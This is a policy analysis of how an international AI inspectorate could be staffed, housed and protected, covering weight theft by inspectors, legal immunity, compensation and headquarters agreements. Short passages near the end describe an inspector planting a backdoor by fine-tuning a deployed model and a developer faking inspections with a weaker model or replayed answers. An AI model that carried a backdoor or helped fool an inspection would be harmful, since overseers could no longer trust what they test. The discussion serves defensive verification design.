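**Nationality balance** helps most when inspectors work in pairs from rival countries. A Chinese inspector would have a strong reason to report an American colleague who plugged in a drive, and vice versa. But pairing would not stop either inspector from remembering a training method. Recruiting from more countries also gives more intelligence services a chance to get an agent onto the staff, so the staff should be diverse but the group allowed near weights should be small.

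**Tenure limits** stop a spy from staying for decades, but they increase the number of former insiders. The OPCW generally limits service to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An inspectorate with 100 posts and a seven-year limit would produce at least 14 former inspectors a year, compared with five if everyone stayed for twenty years. AI inspectors should be able to stay longer, and should move between companies and countries so that none gets too close to one laboratory.

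**Cooling-off periods** would partly protect the secrets that inspectors remember. An inspector could agree not to work for an AI developer for 18 months after last seeing confidential training methods, when many of those methods would be out of date. New recruits could likewise wait a year or two before inspecting their former employer or its competitors. Courts may refuse to enforce the ban on later work, particularly in California, where the law voids most agreements not to compete. The inspectorate could instead keep paying former inspectors during the 18 months and stop if they joined a developer, but a company that badly wanted the information could easily make up the lost salary.

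## Can an inspector who steals weights be prosecuted, and who pays?

An inspector who steals model weights could probably be prosecuted, because American courts have repeatedly held that spying is not part of an international official's job. Bringing the inspector to trial would be harder. The OPCW accepts no liability when its staff leak secrets. A 1998 American law on chemical inspections lets companies claim compensation from the US government instead, but that law would be a poor fit for model weights.

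Suppose an AI treaty copies the OPCW's rules and Congress copies the American law that implements them. An inspector visits a developer in California, copies a model's weights onto a hidden drive and flies home. Six months later, a company in the inspector's home country releases a nearly identical model.

### Is theft an official act?

If guards noticed an inspector copying weights to a drive during the visit, the police could do very little, even while the inspector still had the drive. The inspector would keep a diplomat's protection until leaving the country, and whether the copying was an official act would matter only after that.

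A 1978 spy case shows the difference between the two kinds of immunity. The FBI arrested three Soviet citizens who were collecting secrets from a US Navy officer. One, Vladimir Zinyakin, worked at the Soviet mission to the UN and had diplomatic immunity, so the United States expelled him, according to *Espionage* (1989), published by the Navy's investigators, NISCOM. The other two, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, worked for the UN itself and stood trial.

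In *United States v. Enger* (1978), Judge Lacey rejected claims to diplomatic immunity by Enger and Chernyayev, two Soviet UN employees accused of espionage. As UN employees, they had immunity only for acts within their official functions, which did not include espionage. Enger was a political affairs officer, and Chernyayev worked on staff training and examinations. The Soviet ambassador pointed out that both men held diplomatic rank, but Lacey found that a rank conferred by Moscow had no effect in an American court.

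Other judges had already taken this view. In *United States v. Melekh*, Herlands (1960) denied immunity to the head of a UN Russian-language section, whom prosecutors accused of paying for information about military sites. In *United States v. Egorov* (1963), another New York court denied it to a UN employee who worked in personnel.

These rulings would help a prosecutor less than they seem to. Neither Melekh nor Enger argued that the alleged spying had anything to do with his UN work. Herlands wrote that Melekh would have had complete immunity if it had been "ancillary to his United Nations functions". An AI inspector's job is to examine models, so the inspector could claim to have copied the weights to preserve evidence. That defence should fail if the copy went to a company, but courts have to settle immunity before the trial, and the prosecutor might not be able to show where the copy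 went by then. An AI treaty could rule out this defence by stating that taking weights off site is never an official act.

The American judges decided for themselves which acts were official, and the UN did not contradict them. In the Enger case, its legal counsel only described the two men's jobs and confirmed that both were on special leave with full pay. In 1956, by contrast, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld dismissed a Soviet translator for activities beyond his official capacity, according to the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Press Release No. 2447* (1956).

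Since the International Court of Justice's 1999 opinion in the Cumaraswamy case, courts have been expected to start from the organisation head's view of whether an act was official. Prosecution would be much easier if the head declared the theft unofficial, but the head could delay it for years by defending the inspector.

### When would the organisation lift the immunity?

A waiver would end the argument over official acts. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the Director-General must promptly investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if there are sufficient signs of one. In serious cases the Director-General "may" waive immunity. The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2019), sets out the procedure:

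1. The Director-General notifies the states and staff involved in writing, then reviews whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that a breach occurred.
2. If there is, the Director-General can suspend the suspect or cut off their access to secrets while the investigation continues.
3. The Director-General reports on whether the breach was deliberate, how much damage it did and who gained from it. If this takes more than three months, those involved, except the suspect, should get a progress report.
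4. The Director-General decides on discipline and, separately, on a waiver.

An AI inspectorate should secure a suspected thief's devices before telling them anything, because a thief with a copy of a model could use the warning to hide the drive or upload its contents. Immediate written notice makes sense for accidental breaches, such as an employee leaving a file on a train.

A waiver also requires that the breach was serious, that the investigation established who was responsible, and that somebody suffered damage as a result. In the invented case, the damage might not become visible until the rival released its model. If the copy only sat on a foreign server, there might be no damage in the policy's sense, even though the server's owner could use the model at any time.

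Even when a case meets all these conditions, the Director-General does not have to waive immunity, and the inspector can appeal a waiver. An AI treaty should count unauthorised copying as damage in itself. It should also require the Director-General to waive immunity when the conditions are met, as the IAEA's rules do in some cases. The treaty should set a deadline for the waiver, perhaps two weeks after the finding.

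The OPCW has little power to discipline staff once they have left. It can censure them, refuse to rehire them and take away financial entitlements such as those from its staff savings fund. Losing those savings would hardly deter an inspector whom an AI company had paid several million dollars.

If the American government rejected the Director-General's report, it could ask the ConfidentialityOmmission to take up the dispute. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. It tries to mediate first, and if that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can agree to let the Commission make a binding decision, but the policy does not offer this for a dispute between a state and the OPCW. The developer could not bring a case to the Commission.

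### Where could a trial take place?

After an inspector's immunity is waived, some country still has to hold the trial. Under OPCW policy, proceedings are expected to follow if the Director-General or an affected state requests them, but states must work out case by case whose courts have jurisdiction. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) recommended more study of both national jurisdiction and compensation, but more than twenty years later the policy still left both to states.

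The United States would have the strongest interest in prosecuting and has suitable laws. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, wrongly disclosing confidential business information carries up to five years in prison, for OPCW staff as well as American officials. The more general Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. But the inspector would have gone home, and many countries, including China, do not extradite their own citizens. The trial might have to wait until the inspector travelled to a country that would extradite them.

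The inspector's home state could try the inspector if its law covers crimes its citizens commit abroad, as China's criminal code generally does. It would need evidence from California, which the developer might be reluctant to send to a rival's government. It might also need a waiver, because functional immunity can protect officials from prosecution even by their own country. A government that had ordered the theft would not want a trial.

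A treaty could require every member to make it a crime for an inspector to steal weights, and to either try or extradite any suspect on its territory, as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking does. This would work reasonably well against an inspector bribed by a company. It would work less well if a government was behind the theft, because that government could hold a short trial and acquit the inspector.

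Losing the argument over immunity also did not keep the Soviet spies in prison for long. Enger and Chernyayev were each facing 50 years when the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents in 1979. American prosecutors dropped the charges against Melekh in 1961 on condition that he leave the country, and Egorov went home in a 1963 exchange. An inspector who stole weights for a powerful government could hope for similar treatment.

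### How can a company claim compensation?

The developer could not recover its losses from an inspectorate with the OPCW's rules. The OPCW annex states that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. The negotiators probably wanted to protect the OPCW's finances, since its yearly budget has generally been below €100 million and one large claim could bankrupt it.

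Congress filled this gap for American sites by making the United States government the defendant. Section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code treats the actions of OPCW inspectors as actions of the United States for a public purpose. If an inspector takes a company's secrets, the company can claim that the government has taken its property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. The Supreme Court had already held in 1984, in a case involving the chemical company Monsanto, that a trade secret can be property in this sense.

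The developer in the invented case would have to notify the State Department at least a year before suing. During that year, the department would seek redress by diplomacy or other means. Even if the developer gave notice on the day the rival released its model, it could not sue until 18 months after the theft.

The case would then go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The developer would have to present a prima facie case (enough evidence to win if nobody rebuts it) that someone took or disclosed its secrets without permission because of what an inspector did or failed to do. The government would then bear the burden of disproving the claim. It could not rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that normally prevents people from suing a state without its consent.

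In deciding whether the developer has made its case, the court must consider five factors, among others:

- the value of the information
- how available it was
- how far it was based on patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property
- its significance
- whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection

The United States then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, and to punish them.

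| Target | What the law provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector | Sanctions for at least ten years, including frozen assets; a visa ban | A court has held the United States liable for what the inspector did; the visa ban also requires a wilful disclosure |
| A foreign company that helped | The same sanctions; a visa ban for its senior officers and controlling shareholders | It knowingly helped such an inspector disclose American business secrets; the visa ban requires a proven claim |
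| A foreign government that helped | Sanctions for at least five years, including limits on arms sales, aid, bank credit and landing rights | The President finds "persuasive information" that it knowingly helped such an inspector |
| The inspector's own country | A lawsuit by the US Attorney General | The inspector acted on its behalf and it refuses to reimburse the United States |

The visa bans extend to spouses and minor children. The sanctions may end early if the offender repays the United States in full. The President can waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons.

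The sanctions can be imposed only after a court has held the United States liable for the inspector's actions, which in the invented case would probably be years after the theft. Some of them would also change little for China, because the United States has barred arms sales to it since 1989. The lawsuit for reimbursement is available only against the inspector's own country, so a government could avoid it by recruiting an inspector from another country.

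The developer's one quicker option is to sue the foreign company directly. The section lets an American company do this if the foreign company acquired or used property that an inspector wrongfully took, without waiting for a judgment against the United States. But winning would be worth little unless the foreign company had assets in the United States or in a country whose courts would enforce the judgment.

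The 1998 Act requires the President to send Congress yearly reports on inspections, partly in classified form, and any company that claims to have lost trade secrets should appear in them. The study *Los privilegios e inmunidades* found almost no legal conflicts over the OPCW's privileges and immunities by 2015, so companies had probably made little or no use of section 6713 by then.

### How could the developer prove copying?

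The fifth factor, technology emerging elsewhere, is better evidence of theft in chemistry than in AI. If a company spent decades perfecting a secret process and a foreign plant adopted it a year after an inspection, a judge could reasonably suspect theft. But AI developers often catch up with each other in months without stealing anything.

Suppose that, before a rival releases a comparable model, the probability that the inspector stole the weights is 5%. Suppose also that a rival would release such a model within six months 90% of the time after a theft and 40% of the time without one. The release would then raise the probability of theft to only about 11%.

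Comparing the weights themselves would provide much stronger evidence. Two models trained separately from different random starting values end up with very different weights, while a stolen model still resembles the original after modest further training. File fingerprints would not reveal the resemblance, because further training changes them. The developer would need the rival's actual weights, which it could get only if the rival published them or a court obtained them.

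Otherwise, the developer would have to compare the two models' answers. Similar answers are weak proof of theft, because the rival could have trained its model on the original's answers. This practice is called distillation, and a paying customer has enough access to do it.

A developer could prepare for this by training its model to give nonsense answers to five secret questions. If an unrelated model had a one in a thousand chance of giving each planted answer, its chance of matching all five would be 10⁻¹⁵, assuming the answers were independent. A distilled model would probably not give the planted answers either, since its makers would not have known which questions to ask. But a thief who suspected this could try to train the model to stop giving them.

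None of these methods identifies the thief, who could have been an employee or a hacker. Giving inspectors a specially marked copy, as Mistral did with its customer, would narrow the search. However, the marks would change the copy's fingerprint so that it no longer matched the deployed model's, and inspectors could not use it to prove they were testing the right model. Detailed logs of every file that leaves the test machine would be better evidence because they don't alter the model.

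The shift in the burden of proof could also cause the government to lose a case even when it knows the inspector is innocent. A court might accept matching answers and an inspector's visit as a prima facie case, and the government would then have to prove that the inspector did not steal the model. If it knew from an intelligence source that a hacker took the model, it might choose to lose the case rather than reveal the source.

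A developer with poor security would also have a reason to blame the inspector, because it could not claim under this section if a hacker stole the weights. An AI version of the law should therefore shift the burden only if the developer produces complete records of its staff's access to the weights.

Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones, so the developer could win billions of dollars in a civil suit over a theft even if a criminal jury would acquit the inspector on the same evidence.

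### How much is a stolen copy worth?

The developer still has its model, so its loss is the advantage of being the only one with it. American courts generally measure compensation for taken property by the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. If the model was worth $10 billion while it was secret and $7 billion after the rival's release, the loss would be $3 billion, even if the rival had saved only $500 million in training costs.

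Both values would be hard to establish, since companies seldom sell a frontier model outright. They would also depend on when the theft occurred. A developer that planned to replace the model a month later would have lost much less than one that expected to sell access to it for another year. Expert witnesses for the two sides could easily disagree by billions.

The rival would still have the weights whatever the court awarded, and nobody could check that it had obeyed an order to delete them. The company that lost them could not disable the stolen model the way it can change a stolen password, so its only real remedy would be to build a better one.

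The public might suffer a larger loss than the developer, for example if criminals got hold of the copy and used it to attack hospitals. Section 6713 also covers claims for personal wrongs by inspectors, so victims could try to sue the United States. Most such claims would probably fail, because victims would have to link the attack to the stolen model and the model to the inspector, despite the decisions other people made between the theft and the attack.

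### Insurance, bonds and a compensation fund

The American scheme protects property that inspectors take under American law, so it would not help a Chinese developer whose weights were stolen in Beijing. An AI treaty would need a remedy that worked in every member state. This could be insurance, a bond from each government or a shared fund, but neither the OPCW's rules nor the MIRI drafts provide for any of them.

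Insurance would be the simplest to set up. If the chance of a $3 billion theft were 1% a year, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, and the insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and the risk of a very large payment. But insurers have no record of such thefts from which to estimate that chance. They might also exclude theft by governments, which are among the most likely thieves. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks.

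A bond would put direct pressure on governments. Each member would deposit money with a neutral bank and forfeit it if a tribunal found that the member had ordered a theft. If a stolen model were worth $10 billion to a government and the tribunal identified the culprit half the time, the bond would have to exceed $20 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. If the tribunal identified the culprit only one time in five, the bond would have to exceed $50 billion. Few governments would deposit that much, though a smaller bond could still compensate victims.

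A compensation fund could pay without first establishing which government was responsible. An international fund already does something similar for oil spills from tankers, using contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. If ten AI developers contributed $100 million each, the fund could cover a third of a $3 billion loss. But it would not discourage theft, and developers would in effect be paying for losses caused by one another's spies.

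The fund and the bond would work best together. The fund could pay part of the developer's loss within a few months of a finding that an inspector had copied the weights. A tribunal would take longer to decide whether a government had ordered the copying. If it found that one had, the fund would recover its money from that government's bond, whatever the inspector's nationality. The fund should pay less to a developer that had ignored agreed security rules, so that companies would still have a reason to keep their own sites secure.

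## What would a headquarters agreement have to guarantee?

A headquarters agreement for an AI inspectorate would have to protect its data and its supply of computing power as well as its building and staff. The IAEA's agreement with Austria and the OPCW's with the Netherlands offer good wording for the building and staff. But they bind only the host state, and an AI inspectorate would depend on chips, software and perhaps cloud storage from companies subject to other governments' laws. The International Criminal Court, which is also in The Hague, has had this problem since the United States sanctioned its prosecutor in 2025.

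### The standard guarantees

The Austrian agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), took effect in March 1958. According to the Dutch government's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Organisation* (1997), the Dutch agreement took effect in June 1997. It repeats some of the Austrian clauses almost word for word.

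No Austrian official may enter the IAEA's premises on duty without the Director General's consent. The OPCW has the same protection from Dutch officials, though firefighters may assume consent if they cannot reach its Director-General in time. Austrian law generally applies inside the IAEA's buildings, but both organisations can make regulations that override conflicting national law on their premises, even while a tribunal is deciding whether they had the power to make them. An AI inspectorate with the same power could delete data that national law would otherwise require it to keep.

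Both hosts must use due diligence to keep intruders away and must provide police at the boundary. They must also use their powers to secure electricity, water and telephone service, and in a shortage must give the organisation the same priority as essential government agencies. The Netherlands promises this only "as far as it is within their competence", which leaves some doubt about whether the promise covers services that private companies run.

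Archives are inviolable wherever they are held. The Austrian definition lists documents, films and sound recordings, and the OPCW's adds computer data. Official communications are also protected, and both organisations may use codes and sealed bags. Neither host may apply its own import and export restrictions to goods for official use.

Staff immunities in the host state vary with rank. OPCW staff who are Dutch citizens get less protection than their foreign colleagues, and the headquarters agreement does not clearly shield them from arrest. The Director-General has the same duty as the IAEA to waive immunity in the host state, but a waiver for inspections abroad is optional. A technician who stole a file from the OPCW's own laboratory would therefore be easier to prosecute than an inspector who stole one in California.

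Three arbitrators settle disputes with the host, and their decision is final. The Netherlands cannot end its agreement without the OPCW's consent. Austria also needs the IAEA's consent to end its agreement, unless the IAEA moves its seat elsewhere.

Both hosts also promised to match any better terms they later give another organisation. If the Netherlands offered an AI inspectorate stronger protection for its data, the OPCW could ask for the same, which might make Dutch negotiators less generous to the inspectorate.

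### Guarding a network as well as a building

The Netherlands had to act on its duty to protect the OPCW in April 2018, when four Russian military intelligence officers flew to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at the hotel next to the OPCW, according to HSToday. The car contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April with help from Dutch civilian intelligence and Britain, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* explains. The Netherlands expelled the men immediately. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the men had not breached the OPCW's security, DutchNews.nl (2018) reports.

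The headquarters agreement requires the Netherlands to guard against people who try to enter the building or cause a disturbance nearby. The men in the car had done neither in the ordinary sense, but the Netherlands protected the network anyway. In its statement on the case, OPCW (2018) described the host as responsible for due diligence in protecting the headquarters. A new agreement should mention networks explicitly, so that a less willing host could not argue that its duty covers only the building and its surroundings.

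Even then, due diligence requires only a reasonable effort, so a host would not breach it merely because an attack succeeded. The protection inspectors get would depend largely on how good the host's intelligence service is and who its partners are. British help was useful in 2018, but China might object to British or American intelligence officers watching the surroundings of an AI inspectorate. Anyone watching for spies there would also learn who visits the building.

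The Russians needed a nearby car park because Wi-Fi has a short range. An attacker working over the internet could stay in another country, and the host might notice the attack only by examining the inspectorate's network traffic. Austria may not examine the IAEA's traffic in this way, because the agency's official communications are immune from "any other form of interception". An AI inspectorate would be safer if it monitored its own network and the host passed on warnings.

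An AI inspectorate would need those warnings within hours, because it might have to disconnect a machine before someone copied a model. According to the OPCW's statement, Dutch officials briefed its Director-General on 4 October, nearly six months after the operation in the car park ended. They may have told the OPCW privately much earlier, but the agreement set no deadline.

### Files held in another country

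The OPCW's archives are inviolable "wherever located and by whomsoever held", but the agreement that contains those words binds only the Netherlands. If an inspectorate in The Hague kept its test results with an American cloud company in Ireland, the Dutch police could not seize them, but the Dutch agreement would not stop an Irish or American court from ordering the company to hand them over. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can demand data that a provider controls even if the provider stores it abroad.

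States could close much of this gap by protecting the archives in the main treaty, which would bind every member. The inspectorate could also encrypt its files and keep the keys at its headquarters. A company storing the files could then hand over only unreadable data, though it could still close the inspectorate's account.

A data embassy offers stronger protection. It is a set of computers that one state keeps in another under a treaty, so that its records survive a cyberattack or invasion at home. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such treaty in 2017, and Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. OECD OPSI, which studies innovation in government, explains that Estonia's computers are in a data centre that the Luxembourg government owns.

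The treaty's text is in *Projet de loi* (2017), from Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés. Its preamble concedes that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is "not sufficient" for hosting data, so the two governments wrote their own rules:

- Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency.
- Everything Estonia stores there counts as its archives, and nobody may search or seize it.
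- Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from legal process.
- Luxembourg must protect the rooms as well as it protects its own.
- Either side may end the treaty with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may then hand the data only to Estonia's representative.

If Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's legal representative, it must guard the data until one comes forward. This would be useful if an invader set up a rival government. An AI inspectorate could face a similar problem if its members fell out and two people each claimed to be its director.

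The treaty gives no immunity to individuals, which makes it easier for a host to accept. The inspectorate could use the same arrangement for a backup site, and its technicians could visit under ordinary law or a short additional agreement.

Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is a better model for protecting inspection reports and file fingerprints than for protecting weights. Luxembourg would gain little by copying Estonia's land register, but almost any government would be tempted to copy a frontier model's weights. The OPCW's definition of "archives" also covers computer data that the organisation holds but does not own. Applying it to weights would shield them from outside checks, making it harder to catch an inspectorate that kept a copy too long. A better rule would bar the host state from seizing the weights but treat them as the developer's property, so that an auditor could check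 that they had been deleted.

### When suppliers obey another government

In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. Three months later, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited Court staff who said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. He also lost access to his British bank accounts.

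Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Both versions could be true, since one person can lose an account while everyone else's still works. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the Court had made the decision (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

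Whoever closed the account, the legal pressure came from the US government. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person and risk severe civil and criminal penalties if they do (Opinio Juris, *Artificial Sanctions*, 2025). A supplier can therefore cut off an official even if it has no hostility towards the organisation. The Court reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source package (Scottish Legal News, *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*).

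On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the Court itself. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). In *US sanctions against the ICC*, Anderson (2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the Court and its supporters, which would expire in April 2027. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing the American government over sanctions on them personally.

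The Netherlands also has a headquarters agreement with the Court, but cannot release an American company from American law. It could forbid companies on its territory to comply with that law. An EU regulation from 1996 does this for certain American sanctions, but a company that operates in both the EU and the United States then has to break one law or the other.

An AI inspectorate would start from a better position than the Court, because the United States never joined the Court and rejects its authority over Americans. If the United States joined an AI treaty, it would presumably want the inspections to work, at least until inspectors accused an American company of cheating. The scholar Benjamin Thorne is more pessimistic about Washington's intentions. In *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview published nine days before the October sanctions, he suggested that the administration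 might see the Court as "an institutional pilot".

The main treaty should forbid members from sanctioning the inspectorate, its staff or its suppliers over their official work. In the United States, Congress would need to exempt them in the law that gives the President sanctions powers, since the treaty alone might not protect a supplier in an American court.

Milward told the MPs that Microsoft sells a version of its cloud software that can run for a time without an outside connection, and that it has promised to defend government customers in American courts. Both safeguards would help, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than an inspection. One of the MPs, Charlie Maynard, replied that the American government has "a much bigger stick" than any of Microsoft's other customers, which is hard to dispute.

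### Chips, updates and electricity

An inspectorate could avoid commercial clouds by buying its own machines, and it would need few of them. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, six chips can hold a model with a trillion one-byte parameters, and a standard eight-chip server would have some memory left for running tests.

Fine-tuning takes more memory. Updating every weight by the usual method requires about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model. That would fill 84 chips, or eleven servers. Methods that adjust only a small number of added weights need far less.

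Eleven servers would fit in one room, but the inspectorate would still have to import them. The OPCW's exemption covers only restrictions "imposed by the [Dutch] Government". American rules on exporting advanced chips depend on the destination and have changed several times since 2022. If the host country needed a US licence for each shipment, the US government could delay the inspectorate's work, so the treaty should provide for a standing licence that also covers spare parts and repairs.

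Software updates are harder to stockpile. Manufacturers regularly fix security flaws in the software that controls their chips, and an inspectorate cut off from those fixes would be keeping other people's secrets on machines with known vulnerabilities. Some checks that a chip is genuine also rely on records the manufacturer keeps online. The inspectorate could store copies, but they would gradually go out of date. It could also refuse to load weights onto any machine that had missed an important update, but a supplier could then stop the tests by withholding one.

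A hostile host could also cut off the electricity. Eleven servers might draw about 150 kilowatts, plus power for cooling, and diesel generators can supply both for as long as the fuel lasts. Losing the internet connection would disrupt communications with inspectors abroad more than tests, and a satellite link would be a reasonable backup. The OPCW needs Dutch consent to install a radio transmitter, so an AI inspectorate should get permission for the satellite link in the agreement itself.

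Arbitration would be too slow to enforce any of these guarantees. Under the Dutch agreement, if one side refuses to name an arbitrator, the other must wait two months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Choosing the chair can take another two months. The Austrian agreement allows six months for choosing the chair.

### Can a host withdraw its protection?

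The International Court of Justice considered a related question in an advisory opinion on 22 October 2025. Israel had passed laws ending its cooperation with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, after accusing some of the agency's staff of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The UN General Assembly asked the Court what obligations Israel had to the UN in the occupied Palestinian territory.

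The International Court of Justice found by ten votes to one in *Obligations of Israel* (2025) that Israel must respect the immunities of UN staff and the inviolability of UN premises. These protections continue during armed conflict. If it is unclear whether a building still counts as UN premises, the UN's view gets the same strong presumption as in the Cumaraswamy case. A state that suspects abuse must use the agreed procedures for settling disputes and may not revoke the protections on its own.

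The last point would help an AI inspectorate most. A host that accused a staff member of spying would have to ask for a waiver or go to arbitration, and could not search the building. But the Court limited its finding to the UN, so an inspectorate outside the UN system would have to rely on its own treaty.

The Court also confirmed that states may decide whether to accept an organisation's headquarters on their own territory. Israel could not claim the same freedom in the occupied territory, because it has no sovereignty there. Once a host has signed an agreement, the terms of that agreement determine how it may withdraw. Estonia's rule of 24 months' notice is more realistic than the Dutch and Austrian rule of mutual consent, because an inspectorate could hardly work in a country that wanted it gone, and two years would be enough time to move.

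The opinion had little immediate effect. Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the findings, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025). By the UN's count, 366 of its personnel had died in Gaza between October 2023 and August 2025. Legal protection works best when the host already wants to keep its word, so the choice of host matters at least as much as the wording of the agreement.

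### Which country should be the host?

The United States or China would be the most convenient host in some ways, because each has frontier developers, chips and many of the people an inspectorate would want to hire, and some of the models could stay in the country. But each would probably refuse to send its secrets to an inspectorate in the other. A host also controls visas. In 1988 the United States refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who had planned to address the UN in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

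*AI needs trust*, published by Australia's Lowy Institute in September 2026, proposes that Australia develop ways of verifying AI agreements. It argues that a country with frontier developers might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to learn a rival's methods, whereas Australia has no such companies to favour and no advanced programme that stolen methods could improve. The article does not propose that Australia host an inspectorate's headquarters, but the same reasoning applies to choosing a host country.

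The argument is more convincing for training methods than for weights. A country needs a strong AI industry to make much use of a rival's training method, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model. A government with no frontier model might even gain more from a copy than one whose companies were only a few months behind. Australia has 160 data centres, according to the article, and some of them could presumably run a stolen model.

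The Lowy Institute also concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia shares intelligence closely with the United States, so it could pass on secrets it had no use for itself. The Netherlands has long experience with the OPCW and the International Criminal Court, but it is a NATO member and has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China, partly under American pressure.

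A neutral state such as Austria or Switzerland would be easier for both sides to accept, but neutrality does not keep spies away. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. Austrian law has long punished espionage mainly when it harms Austria, so it may not cover spying on an international organisation based in Vienna. A neutral host would need to make spying on the inspectorate a crime and have a security service capable of catching the spies.

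On balance, a neutral state looks like the best choice for the headquarters, provided it can protect a network as well as the Netherlands did in 2018. The choice would matter less if the inspectorate kept no model weights there, because a dishonest host would have much less to steal.

### Clauses for an AI headquarters agreement

| Subject | Standard rule | Problem for AI | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
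| Entry | Officials need the director's consent, except in some emergencies | A real or staged fire could bring outsiders close to machines that hold weights | Machines erase their decryption keys before anyone enters without consent |
| Protection | The host uses due diligence and provides police | Attackers may be in another country | The duty covers networks; the host passes on warnings within hours and makes spying on the inspectorate a crime |
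| Archives | Inviolable wherever they are | Other states are not bound, and a developer's weights may count as archives | Every member accepts the rule; weights stay the developer's property, and an auditor checks deletion |
| Communications | No interception; codes allowed | The host cannot look for attacks or stolen files | The inspectorate monitors its own network and limits the speed of outgoing links |
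| Public services | Same priority as essential government agencies | Private companies may run the power grid and internet | The host makes those companies give the same priority and permits generators and a satellite link |
| Imports | Exempt from the host's own restrictions | Chips and updates may need another state's licence | Members that export them issue standing licences |
| Suppliers | No specific rule | Foreign sanctions can cut off software, banking and email | Members exempt the inspectorate, its staff and its suppliers from sanctions |
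| Staff | Protection varies with rank and nationality | The host could put pressure on its own citizens who handle secrets | Those citizens get full protection from arrest over official work, or do not handle weights |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators make a final decision | Forming a tribunal can take months | An emergency arbitrator rules within 72 hours, and services continue in the meantime |
| Termination | Mutual consent, or a move by the organisation | A host that wants to leave could stop cooperating while it still has the equipment on its soil | Two years' notice, a backup site in another country, and deletion of any weights before the move |

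## Where should weights be examined, and how should the site be secured?

The safest place to examine model weights is usually the data centre that already holds them, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. But the developer runs that data centre and could fake a test most easily there. Using the agency's own laboratory or a facility that both sides control would make cheating harder, but the developer would have to send its weights there.

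### The developer's data centre

Testing on site adds only the inspectors to the people who could steal the weights. The developer's staff already could, and so could people at any cloud company that hosts the weights. A blog post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that weights are no more secure than the company whose computers they run on.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation because the owner keeps control of access, which reduces the risk that someone copies the weights or training data. Yet they call on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" because AI has no international authority like the IAEA, and they expect governments to fear espionage and resist letting foreigners into sensitive computing sites. In the meantime, they suggest voluntary visits with deeper access than outsiders usually get.

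Some frontier AI companies now voluntarily admit outside researchers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and Anthropic has since given METR staff longer-term access. So outsiders can do useful work inside a frontier company, but nobody has yet shown that a Chinese official could do so in San Francisco, which is closer to the case that worried Tlaie and Farrell.

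Inspectors could also do damage without stealing anything. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risk of theft as high when someone can read the weights, but they judge the ability to change the weights the most dangerous kind of access overall. Their study covers private evaluators, but a government inspector who fine-tuned the developer's working model could also plant a backdoor in a product that millions of people use. Inspectors should therefore fine-tune only a separate copy, which the developer destroys afterwards.

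The developer could load a weaker model or have the machine play back prepared answers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: getting the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work.

Inspectors could partly guard against a rigged machine by borrowing a method from chemical inspection. The OPCW sends its laboratories control samples along with the real ones, so it can tell if a laboratory gets a known answer wrong. AI inspectors could likewise run an open-weight model on the developer's machine and compare its answers with those from the same type of chip at headquarters. A clear mismatch would suggest tampering, but a match wouldn't rule it out, since the developer could program the machine to falsify results only for the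 model being inspected.

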